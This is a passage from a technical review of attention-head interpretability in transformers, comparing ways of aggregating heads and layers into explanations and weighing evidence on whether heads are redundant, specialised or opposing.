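1. Combine the heads in every layer by averaging them, multiplying them or keeping a single head number.
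2. Combine the layers by averaging, multiplying or keeping a single layer.
3. Turn the resulting matrix into one score per token. The options are the row of the summary token, its column, the largest value in each column, or the mean of each column.
4. Replace each token in turn with an "unknown" token, record how the predicted probability changes, and use these changes to grade every candidate explanation.
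5. Keep the candidate with the highest grade.

BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 14 options for heads, 14 for layers and 4 for the last reduction, or 784 candidates per text. The grade rewards an explanation for putting the tokens with the largest effects first. If all its scores are positive, as they are with ordinary attention weights, the grade for a text of $S$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{p(x)-p(x^{(-i)})}{r_i}$$

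where $p(x)$ is the original probability, $p(x^{(-i)})$ the probability with token $i$ replaced, and $r_i$ the token's rank in the explanation. Suppose that replacing three tokens lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.06 and 0. An explanation that ranks them in that order gets (0.30 + 0.03 + 0)/3 = 0.11, and one that ranks them in reverse gets (0 + 0.03 + 0.10)/3 = 0.04.

A strong objection here is that picking the highest-graded of 784 candidates guarantees a good grade. The candidates include the usual rule (average the heads, average the layers, keep the summary token's row), so the chosen candidate's grade can never be lower than that rule's. By step 4, the method has also measured the effect of replacing every token. Sorting the tokens by those effects would give a grade at least as high as any ordinary attention map's, without using attention.

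Fortunately, five of the seven datasets also come with words or sentences that human annotators marked as reasons for the label. Mylonas and colleagues measured how well each explanation recovered these marks, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They also tested a cheaper version of the search, which uses a set of texts to choose one combination and then applies it to all later texts. For BERT, the results were:

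| Dataset | Grade: usual rule | Grade: one choice per dataset | Grade: one choice per text | Human marks: usual rule | Human marks: one choice per dataset | Human marks: one choice per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.528 | 0.366 | **0.374** | 0.369 |
| Cancer abstracts | 0.239 | 0.240 | 0.349 | 0.554 | **0.557** | 0.511 |
| Film reviews | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.242 | 0.176 | 0.183 | **0.188** |
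| Writing style | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.408 | 0.399 | **0.483** | 0.479 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.246 | 0.453 | 0.636 | 0.411 | **0.510** | 0.500 |

Choosing a rule for each text necessarily gives the best grade. However, it agrees with the human marks better than the single choice does only on film reviews, and on cancer abstracts it does worse than the usual rule. For DistilBERT, the single choice agrees better with the human marks on three of the five datasets. So in seven of ten comparisons, choosing for each text improved the grade but not the agreement with people, which suggests that much of the improvement came from fitting the grade.

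The way they validated the grade may help explain this. They adopted it because it correlated with the human marks, at 0.73 on average for BERT and 0.84 for DistilBERT. But they calculated those correlations from scores averaged over all test texts. The correlations therefore support using the grade to choose a rule for a dataset, but provide little evidence about whether it works for a single text.

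Choosing one combination per dataset is more reliable. It matched or beat the usual rule's agreement with annotators on every dataset for both models, though for BERT the gain ranged from almost nothing on cancer abstracts to 0.10 on sentence pairs, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Each combination also specifies how to handle layers and whether to use rows or columns, so not all of the gain comes from the heads. Agreement with annotators also measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A stricter check would use one faithfulness test to choose the rule and another to evaluate it.

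Mylonas and colleagues also counted how often each option best matched the human marks on a text. The mean over heads won 27% of the time and multiplication 1%. One of the twelve individual heads won the remaining 72%, but no head stood out much. Most won 5 to 7% of the time, and the most successful won 10%. An even split over the 14 options would give each of them 7%. The mean is therefore the best default, even though some individual head usually does better on a given text. Part of that is luck, since trying twelve heads gives twelve chances to match the annotators. Searching for the best option also took 132 seconds per film review, compared with 0.009 seconds for a fixed rule.

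### Photographs: filtering the heads before combining them

The X-ray comparison left open whether it helps to filter each head before combining them. Ayyar and colleagues do this in Rollout FEM, their method of separate rollouts and per-head thresholds described earlier. They compared it with plain rollout on a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, using photographs of Mexican buildings and of everyday scenes:

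| | Buildings: rollout | Buildings: Rollout FEM | Scenes: rollout | Scenes: Rollout FEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human attention (higher is better) | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.603 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.324 | 0.323 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| Change under small perturbations (lower is better) | 2.34 | 1.76 | 1.53 | 1.29 |

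The first row compares the maps with where people looked (for the buildings) or pointed a mouse (for the scenes). Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and averages the model's confidence along the way, so confidence falls quickly if the map is faithful. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order.

Rollout FEM matched human attention better than rollout and was more stable on both sets. It was slightly more faithful on the buildings and about equally faithful on the scenes. It also did better on 5,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection, in a test that compares removing the least important pixels first with removing the most important first. The filtering increases the time per image only slightly, from 0.011 to 0.012 seconds.

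It isn't known whether keeping the heads separate improves the explanations, because the method also differs from rollout in its filtering and in how it weights each head. Ayyar and colleagues didn't test an averaged rollout with the same filter, or separate heads without a filter. When they varied the filter on the buildings, thresholds of 0.5 to 1 standard deviations above the mean worked best. Looser and stricter thresholds both made the maps worse, so the improvement depends at least partly on choosing a good threshold.

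The treatment of layers can matter more than the rule for combining heads. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compares two explanations that both average the heads, one applying rollout through all 12 layers and the other using only the last layer. The deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.211 for full rollout and 0.367 for the last layer. That gap is seven times the one between rollout and Rollout FEM on the buildings, though the comparison is rough because the images and the model were different. On a second set of industrial images, full rollout again beat the last layer, but a method that masks random parts of the image and ignores attention beat both.

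Researchers can also keep the rule the same and change which heads it combines. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) studied Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with 128 heads that link words in the prompt to regions of the picture. They generated 100 images of animals and compared the averaged attention for each animal's name with the animal's actual outline. The score is the area the two shapes share divided by the area they cover together.

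Averaging all 128 heads gave an overlap of 0.754 at the best of three cut-offs. Averaging only the 30 heads most responsive to animals raised it to 0.777. The 30 least responsive heads gave 0.617 at the same cut-off, so the full average hides large differences between heads. But with 20 selected heads, the overlap dropped to 0.700, below the result for all 128. Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same images, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Overlap with an outline also shows only that the map matches the animal's location, not that those heads caused the model to draw it there.

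In the clearest example, a prompt asked for a mouse and other office objects on a desk, and the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", the 30 heads most responsive to animals highlighted only the rodent, the 30 most responsive to electronics highlighted only the device, and the average of all heads highlighted both. Someone who saw only the average would learn that the word influenced both regions, but not that some heads linked it to the rodent and others to the device.

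### What recurs across kinds of data

The most consistent result is that averaging or adding up heads produces diffuse scores. Doing so spread importance widely across X-rays and photographs, and probably also flattened the scores for time series. Some form of filtering made the explanations sparser for all three types of data. The filter's usefulness depended on its threshold, and on time series, changing the threshold could reverse the ranking of the rules.

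No rule was always the most faithful. The three rules were almost equally faithful on X-rays, and whether the maximum or the sum was more faithful on time series depended on the test. Evidence from biology is also mixed, though it concerns layers rather than heads. *Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding* (2025) compares the maximum with the average over layers in a model of how immune receptors bind to protein fragments. The maximum did better on most measures, but the average did better on some.

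The rule also seems to matter less for conclusions drawn from many inputs than for the explanation of one. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025), which examines how models process grammatical voice, tried three ways of averaging heads: equal weights, weights proportional to each head's total attention, and learned weights. All three led to the same main conclusions. The first two should agree because each row of an attention matrix sums to 1, which gives every head the same total. Only the learned weights therefore test whether the rule matters, and their only effect was to make the curves from layer to layer smoother. The rule also made little difference to the lookup tables for time series, which pool a whole training set. For a single prompt such as the one about the mouse, however, the choice of heads determined which object the explanation identified.

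## Do different heads carry different information or the same signal?

Averaging the heads can sharpen or blur an explanation, depending on what the heads have in common. In the prompt about the mouse, different heads picked out different objects, so the average blurred two separate facts. If every head had been a noisy copy of one map, the average would have been better than any single head.

### Two models of a layer

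Suppose that every head in a layer detects the same signal with some error. The weight that head $h$ gives to token $t$ is then

$$a_t^h = s_t + \varepsilon_t^h$$

where $s_t$ is the shared signal and $\varepsilon_t^h$ is an error with variance $\sigma^2$, independent from one head to the next. The mean over $H$ heads keeps the signal and divides the variance of the error by $H$. Say the signal is 0.05 for one token and 0.04 for another, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single head ranks the two tokens correctly 64% of the time, while the mean of 32 heads does so 98% of the time. The maximum works badly here because it keeps the largest upward error for each token, which with 32 heads averages about two standard deviations.

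Real weights can't follow this model exactly, since they are never negative and must sum to 1. The errors may not be independent either, because all the heads in a layer process the same vectors. If the errors of any two heads have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{H}\Big)$$

With a correlation of 0.2, averaging 32 heads reduces the variance to $0.225\sigma^2$, about the same as averaging four or five independent heads. Adding more heads can't bring it below $0.2\sigma^2$. The mean also keeps any bias that the heads share. For example, if every head gives the first token extra weight for reasons unrelated to the text, the mean also gives that token extra weight.

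At the other extreme, only one head carries the relevant information. Suppose that one of 32 heads gives a token 0.90 and the other 31 give it 0.01. Its mean is (0.90 + 31 × 0.01)/32, or about 0.038, so it ranks below a token that every head gives 0.05. Taking the maximum reverses the order, with 0.90 against 0.05. Averaging dilutes the signal more as the number of heads grows. With 22 heads instead of 32, the first token would still rank just above the second. The dilution also shrinks quickly if more heads carry the signal. If a second of the 32 heads gave the token 0.90, its mean would rise to 0.066, well above 0.05.

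Whether the mean is wrong in this example depends on whether the model uses what the one head picks up. If that head doesn't affect the answer, even 0.038 is too high. To choose a rule for a trained model, we need to know how much its heads agree and whether the heads that disagree affect the answer.

### Ways to measure similarity

Researchers have measured agreement in several ways, and the results needn't match. One way is to take the tokens that a head attends to most and add up another head's attention to them. Another is to compare whole patterns, for instance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is higher for less similar patterns. These invented pairs of heads show how the two can conflict:

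| Weights of one head | Weights of the other | Same top token? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | Yes | 0.15 |
| 0.56, 0.21, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.21, 0.56, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | No | 0.09 |
| 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.80, 0, 0.20 | Yes | 0.14 |

The heads in the top row rank all four tokens in the same order and differ only in how concentrated their attention is. Yet they diverge more than the heads in the middle row (the earlier "dogs" and "gate" pair), which rank different tokens first.

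Neither measure accounts for what the heads do with the tokens. To compare head outputs, researchers often use *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two heads with identical attention can still have perpendicular outputs because their value matrices differ.

Researchers can also remove a head and see whether the model gets worse. If it doesn't, another head may do the same job, or the removed head's job may be irrelevant to the test.

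### Heads that draw on the same tokens

Much of the recent evidence that heads share a signal comes from attempts to make models faster on long texts. *Sparse attention* saves time by computing only the attention weights that are likely to be large, so it needs a fast way to predict which ones those are. *ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether a prediction for one head would work for the others.

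They gave Llama 3.1 8B a text of about 8,000 tokens with a fact hidden in it. For each head, they took the 1,024 tokens with the most attention and added up every other head's attention to those tokens. The totals were very high except in the first layer, where heads spread their attention widely. They then ranked the tokens by average attention across heads. Going down this shared ranking, each head's attention added up almost as fast as it did when the tokens were ranked by that head's attention alone. The heads differed mainly in sparsity, with some putting nearly all their weight on the first few tokens in the shared ranking and others still giving substantial weight to tokens much further down. The top row of the table above shows this pattern on a small scale.

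Wang and colleagues tested this by averaging the queries and keys of the heads in each layer to make a *proxy head*, then using its pattern to choose which blocks of text the real heads would process. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.5 with full attention and 90.2 with one proxy for 32 heads, while skipping 69% of the attention computation. Qwen2.5 7B needed about four proxy heads, and scored 87.3 compared with 87.9 for full attention. With a single proxy for 64 heads, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 65.0 to 62.2. The method lets each head process a different number of blocks. When they gave every head the same number, performance fell faster as they skipped more of the text, so the differences in sparsity between heads affect performance.

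This is good evidence that heads draw on a common pool of tokens, which is a weaker claim than that they carry the same signal. The pool of 1,024 is an eighth of the text, but heat map readers usually look at a handful of words. If one head gave "dogs" 0.90 and "gate" 0.05, and another did the reverse, each would put 95% of its attention on the other's top two tokens. The practical test has the same limitation, because each real head still computes its own weights within the chosen blocks. The common list is stronger evidence because it accounts for the order of tokens, but that comparison used particular heads on one artificial retrieval task.

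Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, found similar overlap in models that write out long chains of reasoning. They gave Qwen3 8B a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and recorded the 4,000 or so tokens that each of the 32 heads in one layer attended to most at the 20,000th token of its answer. The sets overlapped substantially, both among heads that share keys and across the whole layer, and the same was true in other layers and at other steps. They show the overlap in a picture but don't give a number for it. Some of it would occur by chance, since two random sets that each contain a fifth of the text would share about a fifth of their tokens.

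The method merges the heads' token choices, adds the most recent tokens, and makes every head in the later layers use the resulting set. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3 8B solved 73.8% of the 2024 competition's problems, compared with 74.5% with full attention. It solved 53.3% with TidalDecode, an earlier method in which each head chooses its own tokens.

The merged set's advantage probably comes largely from being useful across layers, so it doesn't show that the heads' individual choices are mostly noise. Both methods choose tokens in one layer and reuse them in later layers. A head-by-head choice then has to suit the head with the same number in a later layer, and that number is arbitrary. When Yang and colleagues chose tokens afresh in every layer, methods that didn't pool the whole layer's choices were competitive. They fell well behind only when an early choice had to serve for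 all the layers above. Yang and colleagues also say that their method doesn't assume that heads behave identically.

### Attention sinks

Some agreement between heads has little to do with the text's meaning. An *attention sink* is a token, usually at the beginning of the text, that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its content. A common explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so the head has to put the spare weight on some token.

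Sinks can make unrelated heads look alike. In the bottom row of the table, both heads give 0.80 to the first token and the remaining 0.20 to different words. They have the same top token, and the cosine similarity of their patterns is 0.94. If we remove the sink and rescale the remaining weights, the patterns no longer overlap, so the cosine similarity falls to 0 and the divergence rises from 0.14 to 0.69. Averaging the heads doesn't remove the sink, because both heads share it. The mean gives 0.80 to the first token and 0.10 to each of the two words.

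Wang and colleagues checked whether sinks could explain their result. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sinks' share of attention grew in deeper layers. But when they removed the sinks and rescaled the remaining weights, the heads still overlapped substantially, so sinks don't fully explain the result.

Recent tokens may account for some of the remaining agreement. Yang and colleagues found that all the heads in the reasoning models attended strongly to the newest tokens, which made up a roughly constant proportion of the important tokens as the answer grew. If every head highlighted the beginning and end of every text, the heads would agree closely, but their maps would depend very little on the particular input. Before treating agreement as a signal, one should therefore check how much remains after excluding the tokens that attract attention because of their position.

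### Swapping heads in graph networks

In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of head changes the quality of the explanation. They studied *graph attention networks*, which classify the nodes of a graph by letting each node attend only to itself and its neighbours. In the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, each node is a scientific paper and each link is a citation. The explanation scores every link. To measure faithfulness, they weakened one link at a time and correlated the fall in the model's confidence with the link's score.

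One experiment used only one head per layer in models with three layers of four heads. Across different combinations of heads, the faithfulness scores had a standard deviation of only 0.0003 on Cora and 0.0002 on the other two networks. The treatment of layers mattered much more on Cora. With four heads, averaging the attention over layers gave a correlation of 0.10, while multiplying the weights along each path to the node and adding up the paths gave 0.87.

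Shin and colleagues inferred from the faithfulness scores that the attention of different heads is very likely similar, but heads could be equally faithful for another reason. A paper in Cora has about four links on average. If each head spreads its attention fairly evenly over so few neighbours, a link's score will depend mostly on how close it is to the node and how many paths run through it, which are the same for every head.

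Another of their results is hard to reconcile with interchangeable heads. For three-layer models on Pubmed, the faithfulness of the averaged explanation fell from 0.85 with one head to 0.71 with four and 0.60 with eight. They suggest that some of the additional heads aren't useful, but if the four-head model had contained both useful and useless heads, swapping them should have made a visible difference. In any case, we can learn little about a language model's head, which attends over thousands of tokens, from a node that attends to a few neighbours.

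### Heads that do different jobs

Early research on transformers found clear differences between heads. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark and colleagues, 2019) found individual heads that attended to specific grammatical relations. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita and colleagues identified heads in translation models that specialised in position, syntax or rare words, and they could remove most of the other heads with hardly any loss of quality.

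Tan and colleagues looked for such differences in a recent model, Qwen3 1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. They computed the cosine similarity between the outputs of all 448 heads. Similarity varied widely between heads in the same layer, and many layers had at least one pair of outputs that were close to perpendicular. They also projected each head's output onto the model's vocabulary to see which word scored highest. In the middle and late layers, the 16 heads in a layer had many different top words.

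They conclude that the heads in a layer aren't redundant copies. That seems right about the heads' outputs, although a wide range includes pairs that are fairly similar. It doesn't conflict with the Llama results, because heads can take different information from the same tokens.

Tan and colleagues then tested which heads the model needed to find a fact hidden in a long text. They made pairs of texts that differed only in the hidden fact, such as a number. While the model processed one text, they replaced a single head's output with its output from the other text and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer disappeared. Only 29 heads, or 6.5%, had an effect of 1% or more. For 407 heads, the effect was below 0.5%. The important heads were scattered, and ten layers contained both important heads and several that hardly mattered. When they disabled the top few heads,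 about 1% of the total, accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to a small fraction. Disabling the same number of random heads did far less damage.

For this task, the model looks much more like the example with one informative head than like 448 noisy copies of the same signal. A plain average over all heads would give more than 90% of its weight to heads that individually make almost no difference.

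The 6.5% figure probably underestimates how many heads matter, because backup heads can hide the effect of disabling one. Tan and colleagues also built versions of the model that kept full attention in only the highest-scoring heads, about a tenth of the total, and used a more efficient mechanism in the rest. These versions were still noticeably worse at harder retrieval tasks and at reasoning. They suggest that their importance scores may be incomplete, or that their training method couldn't preserve the model's abilities under so much compression.

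### Similar attention with different outputs

Heads in the same layer can have similar attention but different outputs. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) studied a version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, using texts of 128 tokens. In the last layers, nearly all the heads had similar attention maps, with most of the attention on full stops and commas.

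The outputs were much more varied. Each head's output vectors were compared at every pair of positions using the dot product, which is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. For each head, most of the pairs with the largest dot products shared one token, which tended to differ between heads in the same text. In a passage about policing at airports, one head mostly paired repeated words such as "airport", while another paired "war" with "government" and "act".

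The distinctive pairs must depend on how a head's weights vary from one position to another, probably including small weights that are hard to see on a heat map. Different value matrices can't fully explain these pairs, because if every position put exactly the same weights on the same punctuation marks, a head would produce the same output vector everywhere and no pair of tokens would stand out. An average of the 12 maps would clearly show the attention to punctuation but hide almost everything that distinguishes the heads.

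### What removing heads shows

The best-known evidence that heads are redundant comes from experiments by Michel and colleagues (2019), which Michel (2020) describes in *Are sixteen heads really better than one?* The researchers took a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and removed its heads one at a time. Very few removals had any real effect on accuracy. In three of the 12 layers, the model did as well or better with only one of that layer's 12 heads.

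Removing heads throughout the model was harder. They ranked the heads by how sensitive the model's error was to each one, then removed the least important first. Depending on the task and the model, they could remove up to 60% without any loss, but they couldn't get down to one head per layer. The differences in importance developed during training. At the start of training a small translation model, removing 10% of the heads reduced its performance by about 10%. By the end, removing 40% reduced it by about the same amount.

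Michel describes the removable heads as redundant, but a head that is useless for one task may be essential for another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, tested this by removing the most important heads first. They trained BERT on five tasks together, then removed 30% of its heads in different ways. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent, and the fourth column averages the results of removing the heads that were most important for each of the other four tasks:

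| Task | All heads | Random 30% removed | Other tasks' top 30% removed | This task's top 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 83.9 | 80.7 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| Matching duplicate questions | 87.6 | 85.4 | 74.0 | 69.4 |
| Matching questions to answers | 90.3 | 85.1 | 66.4 | 57.5 |
| News topics | 94.5 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 80.0 |
| Film-review sentiment | 92.1 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

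Removing a random 30% of heads does little harm, which fits the earlier pruning results. Removing a task's own top heads always does the most harm, so the heads are partly specialised. But for the three tasks that compare two pieces of text, other tasks' top heads matter almost as much. Inference accuracy falls by about 20 points without other tasks' top heads and by about 26 without its own. Topic classification depends much more on its own heads, losing 14.5 points without them but only 4 without other tasks' top heads. BERT therefore seems to have some heads that are useful for many tasks and others that matter mainly for one. Li and colleagues found much less specialisation when they kept the pre-trained heads fixed and trained only the output layers, so some of the specialisation came from training on the tasks.

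Why a head is removable matters for an explanation that averages heads. A duplicate may repeat a relevant pattern, while a head that does nothing for the task adds attention unrelated to the answer. The pruning experiments don't separate these cases, so we can't tell from a finding that 60% of heads are removable whether including them would distort the average.

### How the findings can all be true

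In a hypothetical layer of 32 heads processing a text of 8,000 tokens, each head puts half of its attention on the first token and nearly all the rest on the same 1,000 tokens. The heads differ in which of those 1,000 they attend to most, and each writes its output in a different direction. The model is asked about a date in the text, and only two heads retrieve it.

The overlap test would show strong agreement in this layer, even without the first token, but a comparison of outputs would show almost none. Removing heads one at a time would suggest that all 32 are unnecessary, since either of the two useful heads can compensate for the loss of the other. Removing a random third of the heads would usually leave at least one of the two in place, but removing both would make the model fail. All of these results would be correct, but none alone would show whether the average is a good explanation.

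Evidence from trained language models broadly suggests that heads attend to many of the same tokens but differ in how concentrated their attention is and what information they extract. Part of the overlap seems to reflect token position, and only a minority of heads may matter much for a particular answer. Averaging should therefore be fairly reliable for finding the broad region of a long text that a layer draws on. It is riskier for identifying the few words that decided an answer, because it dilutes a signal that appears in only one or two heads.

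A more direct test would compare only each head's top five or ten tokens, excluding attention sinks and the most recent tokens, with a separate comparison for the heads that affect the answer. High agreement among those heads would justify averaging them. If agreement were low, even an average of only those heads could hide what each one contributes.

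## Should a head count by where it attends or by what it contributes?

Suppose two heads of a sentiment classifier each give the word "good" an attention weight of 0.8. The first head uses the word to add 1 to the output, where a higher output means a more positive verdict, and the second uses it to subtract 1. The mean attention is 0.8, which would put "good" at the top of almost any heat map, but the word's net effect through these two heads is zero. The mean would also be 0.8 if both heads raised the output or both lowered it.

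A rule based on attention weights alone cannot distinguish these three cases, because they differ only in the heads' value vectors and their slices of the output matrix.

### Two theorems about a single layer

Lopardo and colleagues worked out what attention weights leave out, using a small classifier with one attention layer of $K$ heads. Let $a_t^h$ be the attention that the summary token gives to token $t$ in head $h$, $v_t^h$ the token's value vector, and $u^h$ the row of output weights that turns the head's result into a single number. The model's output is the mean over its heads,

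$$f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_h \sum_t a_t^h\,(u^h v_t^h)$$

and the model labels a text positive if $f$ is above zero. Apart from the factor $1/K$, token $t$ contributes $a_t^h(u^h v_t^h)$ through head $h$. Attention is never negative, so the sign comes entirely from $u^h v_t^h$. In the example, this product is +1.25 for the first head and −1.25 for the second, and an attention weight of 0.8 scales them to +1 and −1.

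Their first theorem gives the gradient of the output with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$, the vector that enters the layer:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_h\Big[a_t^h\,(u^h W_V^h)^\top + \frac{a_t^h}{\sqrt{d_k}}\;u^h\Big(v_t^h-\sum_s a_s^h v_s^h\Big)\,(W_K^h)^\top q^h\Big]$$

Here $W_V^h$ and $W_K^h$ are the matrices that make the head's values and keys, and $q^h$ is the summary token's query. The first term is the effect through the value vector. A small change in the embedding changes the token's value vector, the head passes on a share $a_t^h$ of that change, and the output weights map it to the output.

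The second term describes the effect through the key. Changing the token's embedding also changes how much attention the token receives, and any extra attention is taken from the other tokens. This term therefore depends on how far the token's value is from the weighted average of all the values, and it is zero when the two are equal.

The gradient is a vector, so one common way to reduce it to a single number is to take its dot product with the embedding. Since $W_V^h e_t = v_t^h$ in this model, the first term becomes $a_t^h(u^h v_t^h)$, which is the token's contribution in the formula for $f$. The second term can still change the score. Suppose that in the first head of the example, the scaled dot product of query and key is 2 and the other tokens' values have no effect on the output. The second term is then 0.8 × 2 × (1.25 − 1) = 0.4, so the head's total is 1.4, although the word contributed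 1.

The second theorem concerns LIME, which in this analysis swaps the removed words for an "unknown" token. For a long text in which every word is different, LIME's coefficient for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{3}{2K}\sum_h u^h\big(a_t^h v_t^h-\tilde a_t^h\tilde v_t^h\big)$$

where $\tilde a_t^h$ and $\tilde v_t^h$ are the attention and value that an "unknown" token would have at the same position. The first product is again the word's contribution. The second subtracts what the replacement would contribute, so a word scores close to zero if an unknown token would have done about the same. The factor of 3/2 is the same for every word and doesn't affect the ranking. In a review of 99 tokens with only 71 distinct words, the formula still matched five runs of LIME well.

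Both explanations thus use the same quantity, attention multiplied by value and output weights. The sign and size of this quantity can differ from head to head. If $u^h v_t^h$ is zero, the word adds nothing to the output through that head, however much attention it receives.

The theorems cover one layer, with no residual connection and no non-linear step after the attention. Lopardo and colleagues expect a residual connection to be easy to add, because it is linear, but warn that approximation errors could grow from layer to layer. The theorems therefore prove that attention weights leave out something essential even in a very simple case, but they don't provide a formula for explaining a large language model.

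### Heads that oppose each other in a language model

Trained models contain heads that have opposing effects. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on 10,000 prompts that contradict a well-known fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer ("Google") to the true one ("Apple") in 96% of the prompts.

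To see which heads were responsible, they converted each head's output at the last position into *logits*, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words before the softmax turns them into probabilities. They subtracted each head's logit for the true answer from its logit for the false one. A few heads in the later layers strongly promoted the false answer. Two others, one in each of the last two layers, supplied 33% and 37% of the network's total contribution against it.

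The heads on both sides attended mainly to the same word, "Google". The two opposing heads lowered the logit of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". Averaging these attention patterns would highlight "Google" without showing the conflict.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention that the two opposing heads gave to the false answer by five. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the true answer rose from 4% to 50%. More attention from these heads to "Google" made "Google" less likely, but most people would read a heat map as showing the opposite.

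*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and confirmed the main results for GPT-2 small and a larger model, Pythia 6.9B. On a more carefully filtered set of prompts, the same change to GPT-2's two heads raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. However, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three subject areas. Two of these were cars and computers, where product names often begin with the company's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007".

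The heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised than those in GPT-2 small. Only one clearly favoured the false answer, and boosting the two that most favoured the true answer raised that answer's share only from 15% to 22%. Either the newer model spreads the computation over more heads, or converting head outputs into logits misses the heads that matter. Cancellation between a few strong heads is well supported for GPT-2 small on this kind of prompt, but we can't assume that newer models also concentrate it in a few heads.

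### Scaling attention by the value vector

The simplest correction multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the weight scales. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution through one head as

$$\lVert a_t^h\,W_O^h v_t^h\rVert$$

where $W_O^h$ is the head's slice of the output matrix. This changes the picture of BERT considerably. BERT's heads often give a large share of their attention to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. In 992 sequences from Wikipedia, the separator's transformed vector tended to be short where its attention weight was high, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Much of the attention to the separator therefore has little effect on the head's output.

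Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while rarity had almost no correlation with attention. A map of attention weights would not show that shorter vectors reduce the contribution of common words.

With several heads, one can either add up the lengths or add up the vectors and then take the length of the total. Kobayashi and colleagues do the second:

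$$\Big\lVert\sum_h a_t^h\,W_O^h v_t^h\Big\rVert$$

Summing the vectors across heads before taking the length lets opposite vectors cancel. They tested this on German-to-English translation by using the scores to match words in the two languages and comparing the matches with a reference. The error rate, averaged across layers, was 68.5% with summed attention weights and 60.4% with the length of the summed vectors. In the best layer, the error fell from 29.8% to 25.0%, though the results from attention weights there varied by several points between training runs.

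This correction loses the vector's direction. A length can't be negative, so a token that strongly opposes an answer looks the same as one that strongly supports it. A head may also write a long vector unrelated to the answer, such as one that carries information about the topic when the model is choosing between "is" and "are".

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, put some of the direction back. If $o$ is the attention output of the whole layer, a token's contribution through head $h$ is

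$$c_t^h=\frac{o\cdot(a_t^h W_O^h v_t^h)}{\lVert o\rVert^2}$$

A contribution is positive if the head's vector for that token points the same way as the layer's output, and negative if it points the other way. The contributions sum to 1 over all heads and tokens. If a third head in the opening example adds +1 because of another word, the layer's output is 1. The two contributions of "good", +1 and −1, cancel, so the other word accounts for the entire net total.

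They tested the measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by setting value vectors to zero and recording how much worse the models predicted text. At every rate of removal, the measured contributions separated important from unimportant vectors better than attention weights did, whether or not the weights were scaled by vector length. But they ranked the vectors by the absolute size of each contribution, so the experiment doesn't test the sign. The sign also refers only to the output of one layer, and later layers may use that output in a way that reverses its effect on the answer.

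### Keeping the positive part of the gradient

A gradient can connect a head in any layer to the final answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen answer's logit, $y$, with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero and only then average over the heads:

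$$\bar A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max\Big(0,\;\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h}\odot A^h\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the one-layer classifier above, the gradient with respect to $a_t^h$ is $u^h v_t^h/K$ if we treat the weights as independent. Multiplying it by the attention gives exactly the token's contribution to the output. In a deeper model, the gradient also reflects the effect of later layers, which the length of a value vector can't do.

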